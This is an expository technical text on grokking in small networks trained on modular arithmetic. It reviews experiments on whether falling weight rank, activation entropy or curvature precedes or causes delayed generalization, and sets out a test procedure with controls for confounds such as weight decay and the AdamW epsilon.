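Cause and effect are easier to separate in grokking than in language-model pretraining, because researchers can measure the training steps at which a network memorizes, simplifies and generalizes. If simplification causes generalization, it should begin before test accuracy rises, and it should be weaker or absent in networks that never generalize. Forcing the network to simplify earlier should also make it generalize earlier.

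### A test procedure

1. **Fix the thresholds.** Before looking at the results, define the memorization step (such as 99% training accuracy), grokking onset (such as 95% test accuracy), the complexity measure, and the rule for dating its fall.
2. **Save dense checkpoints.** Checkpoints 2,000 steps apart can't reveal a gap of 900 steps.
3. **Include runs that fail.** Train some networks that memorize without generalizing, for example with weaker weight decay, and others on random labels, which leave nothing to generalize. A change that also appears in these runs isn't specific to generalization.
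4. **Train until the measure settles.** The number of steps from grokking onset to this point is the compression lag.
5. **Repeat on held-out seeds.** Use seeds, and ideally tasks, that played no part in choosing the measure.
6. **Intervene.** Impose the simplification early in some runs and prevent it in others. Compare each with a control that has the same side effects.

A test of whether a signal predicts generalization should also measure the signal's lead time and false-alarm rate. The lead time should end when test accuracy starts to rise, because from then on test accuracy itself shows that the network is generalizing. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-generalizing runs in which the signal fires.

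### When the rank of the weights falls

In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) carried out most of this procedure. They trained a one-layer transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues on addition modulo 97 and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. Of the 30 runs with a weight decay of 1, 29 grokked. The remaining run and six others with weaker weight decay memorized the training data without generalizing.

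All 29 networks fitted their training data within 250 steps, but grokking onset varied from step 6,500 to step 21,000. If the rank of the weights fell in response to memorization, it would fall at about the same step in every run. Instead, the steepest fall in the effective rank of the feed-forward block's input matrix came an average of 905 steps after onset. Mehendale and Chopra had defined this measure using the first 15 seeds. On the other 15, the average delay was 850 steps.

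Effective rank also falls early in training for a reason unrelated to grokking. By step 4,000, weight decay had shrunk the random starting weights to 2% of their original size. Random weights spread over all directions, so this shrinking alone lowered the effective rank to about 60% of its starting value. Mehendale and Chopra therefore measured the drop in rank only from step 4,000 onward. It was 60% in the networks that grokked and 15–23% in the seven that didn't.

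They also compared networks at the same training step and weight decay. The table gives the average number of singular directions that account for 99% of the sum of the input matrix's squared singular values.

| Step | Runs that had not grokked yet | Runs that had grokked | The run that never grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 77 | 43 | 84 |
| 12,500 | 72 | 32 | 86 |
| 15,000 | 67 | 22 | 81 |

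Longer training can't explain the differences within a row, so the low rank belongs to the transition itself.

Compression and generalization overlap, and which comes first depends on which point of each curve is used to date the change. The effective rank began to fall 1,888 steps before onset on average, when test accuracy was about 34%, and 37% of the fall was over by onset. But in 28 of the 29 runs, the fall began only after test accuracy had passed 10%. These results are evidence against the idea that the rank of this matrix falls first and test accuracy responds later.

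### Counting directions by accuracy

Another way to measure rank is to keep only the k strongest singular directions of a matrix and find the smallest k that preserves 99% of the network's test accuracy. This k can fall even if the network still uses as many directions as before, because accuracy depends only on which output is largest.

Suppose the correct output is 1.0 and the largest wrong output is 0.9, so the gap between them, called the margin, is 0.1. Deleting a direction that changes the margin by 0.2 can flip the answer. If the correct output later grows to 2.0, the same deletion changes the outputs just as much but no longer flips the answer.

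Mehendale and Chopra found this effect in a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, trained on the same task with squared error. They compared the count based on accuracy with a stricter one, the smallest k that changes the outputs by no more than 10%. This network grokked at about step 12,600.

| Step | Typical margin | Directions needed for accuracy | Directions needed for outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
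| 11,000 | 0.025 | 119 | 122 |
| 20,000 | 0.470 | 65 | 122 |
| 100,000 | 0.611 | 89 | 127 |

Judged by accuracy, the first layer needed almost half as many directions after grokking. Judged by its outputs, it hadn't become simpler at all.

In the transformer, the stricter count did fall, from 27–53 directions (depending on the matrix) 3,000 steps before onset to 11–17 at onset. Mehendale and Chopra call this narrowing "subspace crystallization". In three of the four matrices they measured, the narrowing was half complete 740–960 steps before onset, when test accuracy was around 60%. At about the same time, the excluded loss rose as the network lost its memorizing part.

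For the feed-forward input matrix, the measured time of simplification therefore differs by about 1,800 steps between this count and effective rank. One time falls before generalization begins and the other after, so which appears to come first depends on the measure.

### When the optimizer changes the rank

In the one-hidden-layer network, the effective rank of the first layer eventually fell from 116 to 104, but mostly long after test accuracy had reached 100%. Mehendale and Chopra traced this fall to an AdamW setting.

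Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the small constant in Adam's divisor, AdamW divides by little more than ε. It then behaves like gradient descent with a learning rate of η/ε, where η is the original learning rate. With η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the new rate is 100,000. At this learning rate, the strongest directions grew while the weakest stayed the same size, which lowers effective rank without removing any directions.

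To test this, they continued the same runs from step 20,000 with different values of ε. At that step, the effective rank was 115.1 and the largest singular value was 111.

| ε | Largest singular value at step 100,000 | Effective rank at step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 85 | 117.8 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 120 | 114.8 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 203 | 104.8 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 318 | 94.7 |

Test accuracy was 100% in all of these runs, so the choice of ε alone decided whether the network seemed to become simpler.

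Weight decay opposed this growth of the strongest directions. Effective rank fell late in training by 15% without weight decay but by only 0.5% with a weight decay of 0.1, although onset moved only from step 12,700 to step 13,400. In the transformer, weight decay lowered effective rank instead, because it removed the random starting weights. Differences in effective rank between runs are therefore hard to interpret unless the runs use the same ε and weight decay.

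### Imposing a low rank

If a fall in rank caused grokking, limiting the rank from the start should help. We can limit a matrix to rank r by replacing it with a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, and training A and B. But this factorization also changes the path of gradient descent, and weight decay on A and B favours a low rank even without a limit, as it did in the matrix-completion example. A fair comparison therefore needs a factorized control, which has the same product form but an r large enough not to limit the rank.

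In the one-hidden-layer network, factorization sped up grokking and the rank limit slowed it down. The ordinary network grokked after about 12,500 steps, the factorized control after 1,700, and the network with its first layer limited to rank 32 after 4,100. Without the control, the rank limit would have appeared to cause a threefold speedup.

In the transformer, Mehendale and Chopra capped the rank of either the feed-forward input matrix or the embedding. They trained five networks at each cap for 25,000 steps. The average onset includes only runs that grokked.

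| Cap | Input matrix: grokked | Average onset | Embedding: grokked | Average onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (factorized control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,300 | 4 of 5 | 16,300 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,400 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

A finished network needs only about 13 directions of the input matrix and 8 of the embedding, so most of these caps were high enough to allow the solution. Yet none of them clearly sped up grokking, and 15 of the 20 runs with a capped embedding didn't grok. The groups with earlier average onsets in the table are ones whose slower runs didn't grok and so were left out of the average.

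Some of those failures may only be delays. The embedding's control needed an average of 18,050 steps of the 25,000 allowed, so a moderate slowdown would have looked like a failure. With five seeds per cap, chance also strongly affects the results, which may be why a cap of 24 did better than a looser cap of 32.

A gentler intervention gave a similar result. In the one-hidden-layer network, a penalty on the sum of the first layer's singular values lowered that layer's effective rank to 79 by step 11,500, compared with 116 without the penalty. Onset came later, at step 16,200 instead of step 12,700.

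These experiments are good evidence that a low weight rank from the start doesn't make grokking happen sooner, but they don't show that the later fall in rank is useless. A network may need a higher rank while training is still finding a solution, and still benefit from a lower rank afterwards. Testing this would require preventing the rank from falling during the transition.

### How long the compression lasts

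Rank can continue to fall long after its steepest point. *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, an audit published in July 2026, measured the compression lag in networks with learned embeddings and one hidden layer, trained on addition modulo 59. The lag runs from onset, defined as 90% test accuracy, until the embedding's rank has covered 90% of the distance from its value at onset to its final value. The median lag was 18,000 steps, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. The lag was 1.46 times the time to grok when the threshold was 95% of the distance, and 0.65 times when it was 80%.

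At onset, the embedding's effective rank was typically three to five times its final value. In the networks that grokked fastest, it fell from about 50 to about 7. (The audit squares the singular values before turning them into shares, so its numbers aren't comparable with those of Mehendale and Chopra.)

Networks with similar measurements at onset can also develop differently. The audit held the weight norm at a different value in each group of runs. Two groups with neighbouring norms had effective ranks of 46 and 48 at onset. Later, one group's rank stayed near 42 and it never fully generalized, while the other's rank fell to 12.

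In a one-layer transformer without normalization, the embedding's rank at onset was only 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value. Layer normalization made the lag longer. When the audit added it and changed nothing else, the share of the total fall in rank that was complete at onset dropped from 87% to 25%. This comparison used few seeds, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Rescaling the embedding vectors to a standard size was not enough to delay compression, since 90% of the fall was still complete at onset.

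The 87% includes the early drop in rank from its starting value. Mehendale and Chopra found an early drop even in networks that never grokked, so the figure probably overstates how much of the grokking-related compression came before onset.

According to *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Yunis and colleagues reported in 2024 that validation loss dropped at the same time as all the weight matrices reached low-rank solutions. The audit presents the lag it found as a correction to this result, but the two may be compatible. If the fall is steepest about 900 steps after onset, the two changes would look simultaneous on a plot of a 25,000-step run, even though the last part of the fall could take many thousands of steps more. Researchers who make a claim about timing should specify whether they are dating the start, the steepest point or the end of the fall.

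The end of simplification can also be hard to identify. In networks with weak weight decay, the embedding's rank levelled off near 22 after grokking, then fell to about 4 much later, while the weight norm doubled. Someone who stopped at the first plateau would have recorded the wrong final value.

### Signals that come earlier

Some measures change sooner than the rank of the weights. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* tracks the entropy of the activations just before the output layer. This entropy is 1 if all directions have equal variance and 0 if one direction has all of it. In ten transformers learning addition modulo 97, the entropy fell sharply an average of 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99%.

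The 1,020-step lead would be shorter if it were measured to the point where test accuracy starts to rise. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, test accuracy averaged 16% at 3,000 steps before reaching their 95% threshold and 82% at 500 steps before. If the rise took as long in the entropy experiment, most of the 1,020 steps fell during the rise.

The paper also proposes an entropy of 0.609 as a warning threshold, but this is the average at the moment of grokking, so some networks grok before they reach it. In a replication with five seeds, three networks were still above 0.609 when they grokked. The threshold can also give a false alarm. In a network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15 while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

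From the distance to the threshold, the paper estimates how long a network still has to train, where H is the current entropy:

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 · (H − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of 0.70, this gives about 4,700 steps, with a 95% range of roughly 6,000 steps either way. The paper's reported average error of about 4% is for forecasts made immediately before grokking.

#### Frequencies that line up

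*At-Grok Is Not Converged* cites work by Sivasankar on a measure of how synchronized the network's Fourier circuit is. On modular addition, this measure reached its post-grokking level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking, or about 1,700 on average. Nanda and colleagues also saw the circuit form before cleanup in their run. A measure of the new circuit should therefore change before a measure of what the network removes.

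Mehendale and Chopra tested a related signal, the Fourier concentration, which measures how closely the weights follow a single wave. They also tried the size of the gradient and singular-value concentration, which rises as a few directions of a matrix dominate. They raised an alarm when a signal exceeded its average over an early baseline period by three standard deviations.

| Signal | Baseline (steps) | Early alarms in runs that grokked | Alarms in runs that never generalized | Median lead (steps) |
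|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Fourier concentration | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |
| Transformer, singular-value concentration | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 750 |
| One-hidden-layer network, gradient size | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 |
| One-hidden-layer network, gradient size | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |
| One-hidden-layer network, gradient size | 10,000 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 |

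In the transformer, Fourier concentration rose thousands of steps before grokking began, but it also rose in every run that failed to grok. The rise therefore indicates training progress but does not predict generalization.

Gradient size gave a perfect result with a baseline of 5,000 steps but poor results with the other two baselines. Mehendale and Chopra found this setting by searching 63 combinations, and they treat it as exploratory. Even if they had tested only this setting, zero false alarms in five runs would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 45%.

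#### Curvature

In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) tested a warning sign based on curvature. The method takes one training step on batch A and one on batch B, then returns to the starting weights and takes the steps in the opposite order. Both orders lead to the same point if the gradient doesn't change as the weights move. The commutator defect is the distance between the two endpoints divided by the product of the step lengths.

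In 12 runs that grokked, the defect reached ten times its early value 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. But it also rose to 30–50 times its early value on two other operations that the network never learned to generalize. The defect eventually rose much more in the runs that grokked, at least 500-fold, but early in training the curves overlapped. A threshold of ten times the early value would therefore be a poor guide to which networks will generalize.

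A second statistic separated the groups better. Xu compared ten consecutive weight updates and measured the gap between the second and third eigenvalues of their similarity matrix. This gap fell before grokking in all 12 runs that grokked, and it fell in only one of the 12 controls. However, the controls had no weight decay, so a falling gap may be a sign of weight decay rather than of upcoming generalization.

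Curvature doesn't seem to be the cause either. Xu pushed the weights along the directions in which the two orders of training gave different results, by up to 500 times an ordinary gradient step. All 27 runs grokked at about the usual time.

In another experiment, Xu weakened the part of the gradient outside the 16 directions in which the weights had mainly moved. Weakening it by 75% delayed grokking by 600–800 steps, while doing the same with 16 random directions had almost no effect. This random control is weaker than it looks, because 16 random directions out of about 290,000 contain almost none of the gradient. Suppressing the rest shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor, and Adam's steps barely depend on the gradient's overall size.

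### Interventions on activations and Jacobians

A signal can point to a cause of generalization even if it doesn't reliably predict it. The entropy paper tried to prevent the simplification by mixing 10% of another example's activation into each example's activation during training. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. When the researchers also rescaled the weights to match the norms of ordinary runs, the delay was 8,300 steps.

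This second delay is why the paper ranks entropy above the weight norm as a cause. But mixing also adds information about the wrong answer to each activation, which makes the task harder and could explain the delay. If the examples in each pair are unrelated, mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by about 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²), which by itself leaves the normalized entropy unchanged. The paper acknowledges that it didn't control for all side effects. All ten networks in the basic mixing experiment eventually grokked, although the paper describes mixing as keeping entropy above the threshold.

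#### Penalizing extra dimensions

The largest reported speedup comes from a penalty on the dimension of the activations. In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) penalizes the total variance of each hidden layer's activations outside the d principal directions with the most variance. The penalty starts after the network has memorized the training data.

In a network without attention that was learning addition modulo 97, this reduced the average time to grok from 362,100 steps to 6,900, a factor of 52. For modular division, the factor was 39. In transformers, it was only 1.5 to 2 across three tasks. Kazanskii suggests this may be because ordinary transformers already grok much faster.

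The order of events also differs from the order seen with weight rank. In ordinary runs of the network without attention, the dimension of the deepest hidden layer had halved by step 15,000–25,000, but grokking came at 250,000–500,000. With the penalty, the dimension halved at step 3,000–5,000 and grokking followed at 5,000–10,000.

Part of this gap may come from Kazanskii's strict definition of grokking, which requires test accuracy above 99.9% of training accuracy in ten consecutive checks. A network that generalizes well but still makes occasional errors doesn't count as having grokked, so the penalty might speed up the last few corrections more than it speeds up generalization.

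The comparison also lacks a control for activation size. The network can lower the penalty just by shrinking its activations. Suppose the variances along four directions are 4, 1, 1 and 1, and the target is d = 1, so the penalty is 3. If every activation shrinks tenfold, the penalty falls to 0.03, but the activations still vary in the same four directions in the same proportions. Shrinking the activations could also shrink the logits, which might speed up grokking in the same way as a smaller weight norm. A penalty on the total variance would be a suitable control.

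In layers of 128 units, grokking was fastest on average with a target of d = 64, while stronger compression to targets of 8 or fewer made it slower and less predictable.

#### Penalizing sensitivity to the input

In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) penalized the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the inputs, which describes how strongly each output responds to each part of the input. (The large-step experiments used the Jacobian with respect to the weights.) They proved that, for networks made of linear pieces and without biases, the best solution under a limit on the Jacobian's size has a rank-1 Jacobian at each training example, aligned with that example.

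They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with large starting weights, the setup from *Omnigrok*. With cross-entropy, networks reached 85% test accuracy in 7.6 times fewer steps than with weight decay alone. With squared error, the factor was 1.7. They also tried the opposite, keeping the Jacobian large, which prevented the network from generalizing.

Testing both directions gives stronger evidence than a speedup alone. But the penalty controls the Jacobian's size, not its rank, and the large starting weights had made the Jacobian large. The result may therefore show only that the penalty removes the delay by undoing its cause.

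The penalty did not speed up grokking in a transformer learning modular addition. The embedding stayed less sparse in frequency than in training without the penalty, so the penalty seems to have pushed the network away from the usual trigonometric solution. When Walker and colleagues froze the embedding and output matrices, which makes that solution harder to build, the penalty did speed up grokking. The kind of simplicity that speeds up generalization appears to depend on which solution the network learns.

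#### Do these interventions test weight rank?

The speedups don't contradict the failed rank caps, because the dimension of the activations, the size of the Jacobian and the rank of a weight matrix can change separately. For example, a 128 × 128 identity matrix has the highest possible rank, but if its inputs vary in only ten directions, so do its outputs. Halving all of a network's outputs halves its Jacobian without changing the rank of any matrix. The commutator defect rises before grokking instead of falling, and it isn't a measure of complexity.

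Timing may also matter. The rank caps applied from the first step, while Kazanskii started the activation penalty at step 2,000. When the penalty started at step 500 or 1,000, grokking was slower and varied more between seeds. A network may need many directions to find a useful solution, then benefit from losing the extra ones. An experiment could test this directly by imposing a rank cap only after memorization, with a factorized control that switches form at the same step.

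Lengthening the large-step plateau can also lower test loss, but the same caution applies because changing the step size affects more than the number of active units.

### When further training destroys generalization

Generalization can also disappear after grokking. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* describes an experiment in which Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for about ten million steps. The network grokked, but much later its test accuracy collapsed while its training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin call this collapse anti-grokking. According to *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, test accuracy can fall back to chance.

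The network must therefore have kept changing long after it had generalized, and this time the change was harmful. Prakash and Martin could see the collapse in an exponent that describes how the largest eigenvalues of a weight matrix are distributed, but not in the competing measures they tested. These included the weight norm and two measures that Golechha preferred to it, activation sparsity and weight entropy.

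Shorter runs show only hints of such a decline. In one experiment by Mehendale and Chopra, the test accuracy of networks trained on modular multiplication fell from 100% at step 30,000 to 99.7% at step 100,000, while the effective rank of their first layer was still falling. In the entropy experiments, the activations also kept getting simpler after grokking in all ten runs, which lasted at most 50,000 steps. The paper suggests that a later rise in entropy might mark the start of anti-grokking, but testing this would require runs about 200 times as long.

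Numerical side effects could also lower accuracy late in such long runs, so researchers need to control for them with 64-bit arithmetic and a larger ε before attributing the drop to simplification.
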